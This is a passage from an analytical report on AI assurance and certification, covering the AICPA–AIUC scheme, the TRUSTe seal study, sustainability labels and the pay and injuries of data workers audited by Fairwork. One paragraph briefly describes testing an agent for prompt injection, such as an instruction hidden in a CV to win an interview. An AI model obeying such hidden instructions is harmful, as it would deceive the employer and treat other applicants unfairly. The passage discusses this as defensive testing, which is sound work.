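Some newer schemes combine a review of the company with tests of its product. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint certification for AI systems and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the certification combines the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents.

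The accounting firm KPMG has an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent. KPMG told CFO Dive that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or obey instructions hidden in its input, and that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If the hiring tool became an agent that also invited applicants to interview, a tester could hide an instruction in a CV and check whether the applicant got an interview. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not have to include this kind of test.

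Both sponsors benefit if companies believe they need the certificate. Accountants would gain a new line of work, and AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for agents, according to its profile in a KPMG press release. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners, who are selling the certificate, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The insurance could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has approved causes expensive damage. That incentive applies only to agents that AIUC also insures and to losses that its policies cover.

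The scheme does include a check on auditors. Sensiba, an audit firm, reports that it has provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 and will get full accreditation after a witness audit, in which an assessor observes its auditors at work. The standard's advisers mostly represent buyers, since AIUC's consortium consists of more than 250 security chiefs and other security leaders at large companies. They have good reason to worry about leaked data and manipulated agents, but a review of business risk has no obvious place for rejected applicants or data workers.

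### Why buyers might want certificates

The economic case for certification is that sellers know things about their products that buyers can't see. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as bias, only by observing the system many times, and they can't detect a "Potemkin attribute" without inside information. Potemkin attributes include how a company made its product and whether it met labour and environmental standards. The supermarket could in principle discover bias by examining many scores, but it couldn't learn from them how the model company treated its data workers. Certification may therefore be more useful for development harms than for deployment harms, although most AI schemes concentrate on deployment.

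A certificate can also help buyers distinguish good sellers from bad. Suppose it brings a tool maker £50,000 a year in extra sales. A careful firm that already tests for bias spends £20,000 a year on certification. A careless firm would also have to set up the tests, for a total cost of £80,000. Only the careful firm gains by applying, so the supermarket can tell the two apart without knowing anything about bias testing. The careless firm also has a reason to improve if it can test properly for less than £30,000 a year, since certification would cost it another £20,000.

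Certification works only under certain conditions. Cihon and colleagues conclude from research on other industries that qualified, independent assessors should gather their own evidence and keep checking after the first certificate. Failure should have serious consequences, but the assessment should not be so burdensome that good firms stay away. Buyers also have to care whether a system is certified. Malta launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in summer 2020, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors. By spring 2021 it had received no applications.

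### The TRUSTe seals

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs the sites offered and scanned for spyware. The paper made the same comparison for a stricter privacy seal run by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American network that handles consumer complaints.

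| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBB privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBB privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman shows with Bayes' rule that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe seals appeared on 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

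The explanation is what economists call adverse selection. Suppose the certifier in the hiring example starts accepting a self-completed questionnaire, so that either firm can get a certificate for £5,000. The careful firm is already well known, so a certificate would bring it only £3,000 in extra sales, while the careless firm is unknown and would gain £50,000. Only the careless firm applies, so the certificate now identifies the worse seller. This can happen even if certification doesn't make any firm worse.

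TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own assessments, and the sites paid its fees. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require a member to change anything in response. The share of its members that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to assume that sites which behaved badly later had also done so earlier.

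TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a bad site that has made one improvement may still be worse than the average site. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified, since TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer adware. But most visitors who saw the word "trust" probably did not know that, so the seal could still mislead them. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but that does not explain the gap. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

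The BBB result is encouraging but weak. If sites with its seal had been no more trustworthy than the rest, there would still have been about a 7 per cent chance of finding three or fewer untrustworthy sites among the 287, and none of Edelman's estimates for the BBB seal was statistically significant. The scheme was also small and slow, with a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new ones. An AI certifier that examined every applicant thoroughly might face the same difficulty, since careful audits take time and a tool maker in a hurry can go elsewhere.

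### Lessons from sustainability labels

In *Certification systems for machine learning* (2022), Kira Matus and Michael Veale argue that AI certification resembles the labels on goods such as timber and coffee more than it resembles the technical standards behind computer networks. Phone makers have to follow the Wi-Fi standard because their phones won't connect otherwise, but a hiring tool works just as smoothly if it ignores a fairness standard, so pressure to comply has to come from buyers, campaigners or the law. Like these goods, AI has qualities that a buyer can't see in the finished product, such as the carbon emitted in training a model. Both also have long supply chains, in which much of the work takes place far from the companies that profit most. Thomas and colleagues build on this work.

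The comparison shows why chain of custody matters. This is the commodity trade's term for the records that link a finished product to its source. The Accountability Framework initiative's *Uses of Certification in Responsible Sourcing* (2025) explains that a programme that does not keep certified goods separate cannot show that a particular quantity complies, though it may still support responsible buying in general. Suppose the model company buys 60 per cent of its data labelling from a contractor with a certificate for good working conditions and mixes all the labels in one training set. The company can truthfully advertise the 60 per cent, but the supermarket can't buy a model made only with that contractor's labels, because the model was trained on all the labels.

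A label may also fall short of what the law requires. ECOS (2026), an environmental organisation that works on standards, reviewed schemes including Fairtrade and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and found limits to how well they support compliance with the EU's law against deforestation. And a certificate can be badly wrong about actual conditions, as with certified factories that later burned.

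Competition between certifiers makes such errors more likely. If the tool maker can choose its certifier, it may prefer one that asks fewer questions. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the British government body that succeeded CDEI, warns in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) of a "race to the bottom" that would damage trust in good certificates as well as bad ones. Drawing on interviews with experts in fields from nuclear safety to medical devices, the unit recommends that schemes learn from their results, for example by removing certifiers that perform poorly. It also found that credible schemes are transparent enough for outsiders to hold them to account.

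Someone needs the authority to remove a bad certifier. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) owns its label, so it can stop lenient certifiers from awarding the label. ISO has no label for ISO/IEC 42001, so removing bad certifiers is left to national accreditation bodies, which cannot withdraw accreditation from a certifier that never applied for it.

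## Why does assurance leave out most development harms, and should it?

Even a strict certifier checks only what its standard covers, and most AI standards focus on the finished system or the company that supplies it. Thomas and colleagues argue that assurance in general deals mostly with harms to individuals at or after the point of use, and usually overlooks the collective and societal harms of development. They base this on a review of existing schemes, which can be compared with what other researchers have counted.

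### How large is the gap?

The procedures give the claim some support. None of the official impact assessments compared earlier requires an assessor to find out data workers' pay or the electricity used in training. Züger and colleagues cite a survey of auditing tools that covers fairness, explainability and privacy but lists nothing on the environment.

Research on AI's effects has a similar gap, though it is much wider for people than for the environment. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, using searches that ended in December 2024. It recorded whether each study dealt with computing (making and running models and hardware), a particular application, or wider changes in society. Only 1 per cent of the 768 studies of well-being, or about eight, dealt with computing,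 which is where data labour and mining belong.

Of the 523 environmental studies, 58 per cent dealt with applications, 11 per cent with wider changes, and the remaining 31 per cent, about 160 studies, with computing. That number overstates the attention to development harms. The computing category includes the energy used to run models as well as to train them, and 69 per cent of these studies were positive overall, partly because they reported efficiency gains. Fewer than 5 per cent of all the environmental studies considered water.

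These are counts of research papers, so they don't measure what auditors check in practice. An auditor could check wages at a labelling firm even if nobody had written a paper about it, and a hundred papers on emissions would not oblige anyone to measure energy use.

Governments have also done little. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) looked for laws, strategies and guidelines on AI in 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They found that 39 countries had protections for workers, while 72 had policies on retraining. Only 36 countries had policies on AI's environmental effects, and only six of those policies had legal force.

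The figure of 39 is less encouraging than it looks, because in 35 of those countries the policies address discrimination by AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal or management. That would help the supermarket's applicants and staff more than the people who labelled text for the model company. Coverage is also lowest in some of the regions that do outsourced data work, and only 5 per cent of African countries have protections. But a country could protect data workers well through ordinary labour inspection and still be missing from the 39 because it has no policy that connects this work to AI. Adams and colleagues say they did not assess AI systems or the conduct of AI companies, so their index cannot show what assurers check.

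Slattery and colleagues at MIT collect descriptions of AI risks from risk frameworks. Of the risks they could classify by timing, they label 13 per cent pre-deployment and 62 per cent post-deployment. These figures reflect what the frameworks' writers thought worth listing. A risk counts once for each framework that mentions it, regardless of how many people it could affect.

The share is even lower for incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and labels only 2 per cent of them pre-deployment. The database's own website lists 958 incidents as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and eight as neither. But the database only includes incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report. Journalists may write about a faked video of a politician within hours, but a data worker's nightmares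 are harder to record as an incident because there is no obvious date on which something went wrong.

The classification itself is also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight language models' labels for ten incidents with labels agreed by two experts. On the causes of incidents, which include timing, every model agreed with those labels more than the two experts had agreed with each other. However, if only one incident in 50 occurs before deployment, a sample of ten will usually contain none, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models recognise such cases.

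The count most relevant to assurance is of the subjects that rules and standards mention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* found that environmental harm was among the subjects that the fewest documents covered. A related analysis by the same group found that governance documents mention risks most often at the deployment and operation stages, and less often at the data collection and processing stage. Assessors often take their criteria from such documents, so this is fairly good evidence of what they are likely to look for. Still, a document can mention a risk without requiring anyone to check for it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls its findings indicative, because a language model classified the documents and most of the roughly 1,000 are American.

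These counts make it likely that development harms get less attention, because researchers, governments and people who report incidents choose what to examine for different reasons. But the counts don't measure assurance practice directly, which would require a random sample of audits and assessments, including the many that companies keep private. They also don't measure harm, which would require figures such as lost wages, cases of illness and tonnes of carbon dioxide. So they give no reason to think that only 2 per cent of the harm from AI occurs before release, or that assurers should spend 2 per cent of their time on that harm.

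### Why assurers miss these harms

Assurance leaves out most development harms partly because of when legal duties begin. Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin at sale or first use, and those under New York's law begin when an employer uses a hiring tool on candidates. Companies tend to pay for evidence that a law requires or a customer demands, so that is what assurance firms sell.

The law cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have studied energy far more than data work even though neither features much in AI rules. Ease of measurement probably matters too. A programmer can install free software that estimates the emissions from a training run. To learn whether labelling violent text has made people ill, someone has to find the workers, win their trust and interview them, perhaps against their employer's wishes.

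AI audits also tend to miss development harms because they usually examine a system, while decisions about wages, electricity contracts and suppliers are made by an organisation. Investors and campaigners examine organisations through ESG reporting, in which companies publish information about their environmental, social and governance records. Thomas and colleagues find that neither approach covers AI's supply chain, because ESG frameworks lack guidance on AI and AI audits concentrate on what algorithms produce.

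More reports like the current ones would not close this gap. Google published at least 17 reports on sustainability in 2021. Henrik Skaug Sætra, whose work Thomas and colleagues use, examined Microsoft's reports and found that the company acknowledged problems related to AI but said very little about specific harms. In the hiring example, the model company might publish the total electricity use of all its data centres, and the tool maker might publish an audit of its scores. The supermarket could read both and still not know how much electricity was used to train the model behind its tool, or who labelled the data.

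Shared suppliers make it even harder to connect a harm with a product. The cobalt from one mine may go into AI hardware, phones and cars, and one data firm may label text for a chatbot and street scenes for a car maker. If ten clients each provide a tenth of that firm's work, each can plausibly say that it has little influence over working conditions there. The supermarket is further down the supply chain and has probably never heard of the firm.

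Even large companies with a direct interest in tracing their supply chains find it hard. Thomas and colleagues report that Intel needed more than four years to understand its supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. AI adds further layers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides participants into infrastructure companies, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, firms that deal with users, and the users themselves, and describes large differences in what each of them knows. When so many organisations contribute to a result, holding any of them responsible is difficult, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

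Some harms arise only when the effects of many organisations are added together. Suppose 10,000 organisations each train a model and each causes 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Each is responsible for only 0.01 per cent of the three-million-tonne total, and nobody could detect the difference if one of them stopped. An auditor who examined each organisation separately might reasonably call every contribution minor. Thomas and colleagues point out that in such cases it is hard for any individual to claim to have suffered harm, or for anyone to hold a single organisation to account. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, adds that it is often hard to attribute environmental damage to AI at all, let alone to a particular company.

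Finally, the people harmed are usually far from anyone who could remedy the harm. A rejected applicant in New York can complain to the city, but a data worker in Kenya may not know which product her labels went into, and the product's users don't know she exists. *Expert Assessment* suggests that this kind of distance between developers and environmental damage may weaken accountability. Distance also deprives assurers of information, since complaints are one of the main ways they could learn of a harm not already on their list.

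Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. Legislators chose to attach duties to release and could attach some of them to training instead. Shared suppliers are partly an advantage, because one inspection of the data firm could serve all ten clients if they agreed to accept the result. Harms that exist only as a total are the hardest for assurance to address, because somebody has to add up contributions from organisations that may each have passed an audit.

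### What Thomas and colleagues propose

Thomas and colleagues want AI assurance to be part of the wider assurance of digital supply chains. One of their four main proposals to governments is a sustainability impact assessment for AI, which would combine three existing kinds of assessment. Human rights assessments already follow supply chains and rest on recognised duties. Environmental assessments come with legal requirements for public disclosure and participation. Social impact assessments have involved rural and indigenous communities in decisions about mines and large building projects. The European Commission already uses sustainability impact assessments to examine major trade agreements, though few companies use them.

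In the hiring example, the model company would have to do most of this work, because it decides where to train its model and whom to pay for labels. Before training began, it would list and consult its data workers and the people living near its data centre, as well as the model's future users, and publish the results. The tool maker and the supermarket could then refer to that assessment instead of trying to write their own.

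Thomas and colleagues also want a version of ESG reporting designed for AI. They suggest building on a protocol by Sætra that divides a company's AI impacts into three scopes. For the tool maker, the first would cover its own activities, such as how it runs and governs its software. The second would cover its supply chain, including the model company's training runs and data workers. The third would cover broader effects, such as who finds work in a town where every large employer uses the tool. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro proposes a more modest version for people who publish research on AI. They would report environmental impacts and the number, location, instructions and pay of any data workers. Letting them describe these in words when they have no exact figures makes the duty easier to meet but also easier to evade.

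Investors could put pressure on companies to report, but ESG investing normally considers only financially material issues, those that affect the return on an investment. If the data firm underpays its workers and nobody finds out, the model company's investors lose nothing and may even gain. Thomas and colleagues therefore favour double materiality, under which a company also reports its effects on people and the environment, even when they cost it nothing. Without that change, an AI-specific ESG report would probably leave out many of the harms it was meant to reveal.

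Their proposal for a market in outside audit and certification is meant to make such reports believable. It borrows from a corporate governance model in which managers, compliance staff and internal auditors each check for problems, outside auditors and certifiers support them, and a regulator oversees them all. The problems with certifiers that compete for clients would arise here too, and might be worse, because few buyers could notice a bad report on a distant workplace.

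Thomas and colleagues want public monitoring where industry schemes fall short. Their main model is the European Environment Agency, which gives governments and citizens independent information on the state of the environment. They also want governments to support local communities, campaigners and investigative journalists who uncover harms. Public monitoring is perhaps the most useful of their proposals for harms that exist only as a total, because a public agency could add up the emissions of 10,000 training runs. It also depends least on a company's goodwill, provided the agency has the power to demand figures.

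The plan's main weakness is that it usually asks governments to "incentivise" these measures without specifying a duty or a penalty. Thomas and colleagues themselves say voluntary schemes will not change organisations that profit from exploitation. In 2022, for example, the AI companies Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 jointly recommended treating everyone who works on language models with respect and letting data labellers refuse a task. These recommendations were a reasonable start, but they did not cover the miners and factory workers further up the supply chain. Thomas and colleagues do suggest that governments consider extending the duties in existing AI rules to earlier stages, and the other proposals would probably achieve little without this.

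### Are these harms a matter for AI assurance?

Thomas and colleagues anticipate the objection that development harms are not unique to AI. Companies that make laptops or run search engines also depend on mines, electricity and cheap labour, so supply-chain assurance may be an important but separate subject. Thomas and colleagues reply that AI assurers should work within the existing system and fill its gaps, and that AI has made some old problems worse. General-purpose models, for instance, have made supply chains more complex and allowed companies to take personal data and creative work on a new scale.

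This reply works for some harms but not others. Training runs and much data labelling happen only because of AI, and AI companies choose the data centres and contractors. If AI assurers ignore these, probably no other industry's auditors will examine them. By contrast, an inspector who understands tunnels, dust and child labour can examine a cobalt mine on behalf of everyone who buys from it. A specialist in language models would know less about these things and add to the cost. The AI company should still find out whether the mines in its supply chain have passed such an inspection, and say so if it can't.

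A related objection is that labour, environmental and copyright law address these harms better than assurance does. A labour inspector may be able to enter a workplace and fine the employer, and a court can award damages, but an AI auditor can do none of these things. Copyright owners have already sued over training data. One could argue that governments should enforce these laws properly and that AI auditors should study only the AI systems themselves.

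However, a British labour inspector has no authority over a contractor in Kenya. Some recent French and German laws do apply abroad, though. Tubaro describes how they make large companies responsible for labour rights, human rights and environmental protection along their whole value chains, including in other countries. Legislators wrote these laws for multinationals in general, so the laws may need adapting to AI. Companies would also need evidence that they had complied, which assurance is meant to provide. A company that describes its AI system as legal and ethical also raises the question of whether it developed the system legally and ethically.

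The objection does show that private assurance should not be a substitute for law. If a country has no effective minimum wage, a certificate of compliance with local wage law shows very little. A low rating is also a poor replacement for prosecuting a company that has broken a good law. Legislators should set the limits where they can, and assurers should report whether companies keep to them.

### Broad labels and trade-offs

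A broader label could mislead people more than a narrow one. Suppose a certifier gives the model company 90 out of 100 for fairness testing, 80 for energy and 20 for working conditions. The average is 63, so if the pass mark is 60, the company could advertise its model as "sustainable and ethical AI". A buyer who knew nothing about the data workers might then believe they were well treated. Similar problems have arisen in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has warned banks about greenwashing in sustainability-linked loans, some of which had weak terms and unambitious targets.

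Thomas and colleagues are mainly concerned about narrow schemes. In their example, a company could score well with Fairwork, which rates working conditions on online labour platforms, while doing serious environmental damage. This shows that a narrow label can also mislead, but it doesn't make a broad label any less misleading. A better remedy for both problems is to publish a separate finding on each subject, with its own evidence, so that a good result on one can't offset or hide a poor result on another.

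Fixing one harm may also worsen another. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its models using cleaner energy. Wind and solar power need storage, often in lithium-ion batteries, and more demand for these could increase cobalt mining in places where children work in the mines. The example is weaker than it once was, because many large batteries now use lithium iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt. Still, reducing one harm can easily shift harm to people for whom nobody is tracking it.

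This is a better argument for wider assurance than against it. An assessor who looks only at emissions will record the switch to clean energy as an improvement and never ask about the batteries. One who also looks at labour may notice the problem and ask the supplier which kind of battery it uses. A wider assessment cannot settle how many tonnes of carbon dioxide would justify a given risk to miners. Somebody has to make that judgement, and a published assessment lets other people see who made it and why.

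### Who should pay and who should check

The practical objection to wider checks is that their cost could burden small firms. Thomas and colleagues accept this, and they recommend combining overlapping assessments and adapting them to a firm's size. That would help, but who has the duty to carry out the assessments matters more than how long the forms are.

Suppose 200 tool makers build on the same language model, each with £20,000 a year for assurance. If each had to spend £15,000 investigating the model company's data workers, it would have £5,000 left for testing its own tool. Together the tool makers would spend £3 million, and the data firm would have to answer the same questions 200 times. If the model company instead paid £300,000 for one thorough investigation and split the full cost equally among them, each tool maker would pay £1,500 and have £18,500 left. The investigation would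 probably also be better, because the model company knows which contractors it hired and can make access a condition of their contracts.

Giving the wider checks to separate specialists with their own budgets would avoid most of the risk of diluting technical scrutiny. Someone who is good at finding hidden bias in a model may be poor at interviewing frightened workers, and one person doesn't need to do both. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes recent calls to expand ethics-based AI audits into environmental, social and governance audits. That expansion would weaken technical scrutiny if the same auditors had a longer checklist but no more time. Even with separate specialists, managers and regulators would have more reports to read and might read each less carefully.

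If the model company has this duty, it could choose a lenient inspector. A regulator could prevent this by assigning and paying the inspectors centrally, as in the Gujarat experiment. The duty should also start before training and apply even if the company never releases the model.

On these terms, assurance should cover the development harms that AI companies directly control, and rely on other inspectors for the mines and factories that many industries share. The supermarket would then receive a bias test of its hiring tool from the tool maker and separate findings on data work and energy from the model company, each dated and naming the checker. If the model company had refused to let anyone examine a subject, the entry for it should read "not examined".

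## Can the work and mining behind AI be audited?

An inspector can audit data work or a mine if the firm that employs the workers lets her in. Connecting either one to a particular AI model is harder. In the hiring example, the model company could publish a finding on its data workers only if it knew which contractors had employed them, and a finding on the mining of its cobalt would be little better than a guess.

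### From the AI company to the worker

Data work includes several jobs. Annotators label material, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians in a street scene. Raters compare a model's answers, and testers try to get a model to produce something false or dangerous. Content moderators remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Content moderation is older work, but Tubaro points out that moderators now also train the algorithms that do part of the job, and step in when the algorithms fail.

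AI companies usually buy this work from other firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the non-profit TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, describes one such arrangement. Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to rate its products' output. GlobalLogic employs some of the raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, which often give them no paid holidays and in some cases no sick pay. An auditor who examined only GlobalLogic's payroll would miss the raters hired through staffing firms.

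Tubaro argues that outsourcing lets AI companies profit from the work without having to manage the workers or set their wages, while competition between contractors pushes pay down. Nobody has a good measure of the industry's size. Tubaro cites a forecast of $17.1 billion worldwide by 2030, but The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics forecasts $19 billion in the United States alone.

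### Pay and injuries

In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm, had labelled descriptions of murder, rape and child abuse for OpenAI, so that ChatGPT could learn to filter out such text. According to *TIME*, the lowest-paid workers took home $1.32 an hour, about a tenth of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI's contracts paid Sama. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs.

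More recent surveys have found low pay in rich countries too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. Adding three unpaid hours to the 29 paid ones would reduce effective pay from $15 an hour to $13.59.

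WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives early results from 57 data workers in Kenya. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of about $200 from their main employer or platform, and women about $170. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover a self-employed worker's living and working costs, as calculated by WageIndicator. Six in ten workers found the job mentally exhausting.

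Neither survey used a random sample. The American one recruited people through social media and worker networks, and the Kenyan one took place during mass layoffs, with the help of an association that campaigns for data workers. The surveys are poor evidence of average pay, but fairly good evidence that unpaid waiting and searching are common. An auditor who looked only at hourly rates would miss this unpaid time. Many of the Americans had good reasons for choosing the work. About a third reported a disability, and some said they could not do a conventional job. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinationals, cites research in which workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client.

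The best-documented injuries come from content moderation. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama. The moderators were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and had volunteered for the assessment. There was no earlier assessment for comparison, so the figure does not show how often moderation causes the disorder. Still, the work very likely contributed to at least some of the cases.

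Data firms dispute parts of this picture. Scale AI, a large American data firm, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health support. It also said its hourly rates at least match the minimum wage wherever it operates. Even if all of this is true, a worker may still earn too little to turn down the next task.

### What a court can find out

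The former Facebook moderators' case in Kenya began with petitions in 2022 and 2023. The employment court ruled in June 2023 that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, although Sama had hired them, according to *Kenya*, an article by the German broadcaster DW. Meta appealed, arguing that the court had no right to hear the case, and lost in September 2024, AP reported. The moderators were then seeking $1.6 billion.

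Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination about a sworn statement. The moderators say the statement contains misleading claims, including that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also summoned people who had given statements for Sama. The order was procedural, and the allegations in the case, which include forced labour and human trafficking, remain unproven.

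Unlike a court, an auditor cannot make anyone answer under oath. If Meta tells an auditor that Sama made all the decisions about staff, the auditor can record the claim or look for documents that contradict it. But a court is far slower. In November 2026, more than three years after the ruling on the principal employer, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that a human rights group called The Oversight Lab was still asking for compensation for data workers and investigations of the companies.

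### How Fairwork scores data firms

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has probably done the most to inspect AI data work. It scores each firm out of ten, with two points for each of five principles. A firm can get the second point only if it has the first. The table gives the results of Fairwork's two assessments from 2025, one of Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda and one of a site in the Philippines run by Appen, a data firm founded in Australia.

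| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama | Appen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage, on time | A living wage | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | Safe work | Paid leave and a safety net | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | Clear contracts that last as long as the project | Secure employment | 1 | 0 |
| Management | Fair treatment | Careful use of workers' data, with explanations and appeals | 0 | 2 |
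| Representation | Freedom to organise | Collective bargaining or similar | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | 4 |

Researchers read published documents, question managers and interview workers, whom they pay for their time. They award a point only if they have enough evidence, so a missing point may mean that the firm didn't meet the standard or that nobody could tell whether it did. External reviewers score the evidence separately. The firm then sees a provisional score with suggested changes and can supply more evidence or change its policies before the final score.

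Fairwork (2025) visited Appen's site, surveyed 129 of roughly 1,400 data workers and interviewed 14. The basic wage was about $278 a month, above the legal minimum, but 57 per cent of those surveyed worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. On some projects, software counted a worker as idle after two minutes without activity. One woman said annotators asked colleagues to move their mouse for them while they went to the toilet. When a client had no work to offer, Appen could send people home without pay. Moderators could blur disturbing images, but had to unblur them if they could not otherwise judge the content.

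Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It gave moderators ten extra days of paid leave, stopped using a screen-monitoring program and set up a forum where workers can raise complaints. Some of these improvements would probably not have happened without the assessment.

Sama's record is harder to interpret. In its first assessment of the company, Fairwork (2023) found excessive surveillance, mistreatment of trade unionists and a culture of fear. Sama initially scored zero, but its score rose to five after it promised 24 changes. Two years later, Sama would not let the researchers visit its sites or survey the whole company, so they found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. Fairwork (2025) could not confirm seven of the 24 changes and lowered the score to three.

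Fairwork counted promises when it gave Sama five points in 2023, but required evidence of actual policies and practices when it gave three in 2025, so the lower score does not mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork found that some had improved. One of the three points depended on a late change to Sama's overtime policy. Workers had said that compulsory meetings and corrections could go unpaid. Sama revised the policy to count them as working time, and Fairwork accepted this as sufficient. An inspector would need to check payslips some months later to find out whether workers were paid for this time.

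Other assessors can reach a very different verdict on the same firm. Sama (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had renewed its B Corp certificate, a label for companies with good social and environmental records, and that its score had risen by 19.9 points. Fairwork and B Corp measure different things, so both could be right. But a buyer who saw only the B Corp logo would not learn that, according to Fairwork, Sama's new minimum pay in Kenya, about $238 a month, was still below independent estimates of a living wage.

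Fairwork also scores online platforms, using slightly different principles because most of their workers are self-employed. Fairwork (2025) rated 16 platforms, based partly on a survey of 776 workers. It gave Prolific five points, Appen three, Remotasks two, Clickworker one, and Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers none. All six supply data work, and none got the point for ensuring that most workers earn at least their local minimum wage.

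The newest assessment, Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), publishes no score for Tinkogroup, an Estonian data firm with about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. The contractors earned about $387 a month on average, roughly twice the national minimum wage but below estimates of a living wage, and had no paid leave. During the assessment, the firm adopted a health policy of labelling disturbing tasks in advance and letting workers refuse them. Fairwork argues that public scores create accountability. Without one, clients will find it harder to compare Tinkogroup with its competitors.

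### What a supplier's score says about its client

The model company in the hiring example would pick Appen over Sama if it chose by total score, but Appen did not get the point for safe work, which matters most to someone labelling violent text. Appen's score also applies only to the site in the Philippines, while the company claims more than a million freelancers worldwide. A client should therefore read the findings for the principle, site and type of work that concern it.

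Even a perfect score for the contractor would reveal little about its client, the model company. It would not cover the price the model company paid, the deadlines it set, or how much of its data work went to other firms. An Appen worker reported managers saying, "The client is the client; they pay us." If the model company demands 10,000 labels by Friday at a fixed price, the contractor may not follow its own policy on working hours, even if the policy is good.

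A client can also seriously harm workers by leaving. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (April 2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. The layoffs were about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had recorded a few months earlier. A rule that simply required AI companies to drop low-scoring contractors could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

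For these reasons, Fairwork now offers certification to the companies at the top of the chain. They must write its standards into their supplier contracts. They get the higher of its two certificates only if another audit, one or two years later, confirms lasting improvement. An auditor of the model company could then ask to see the prices and deadlines in those contracts.

### What garment buyers learned from inspections

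Clothing companies have paid for inspections of their suppliers since the 1990s, and some of those inspections have failed terribly. In August 2012, the Italian certification firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard that covers working hours, wages and safety. A local subcontractor had inspected the factory. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out.

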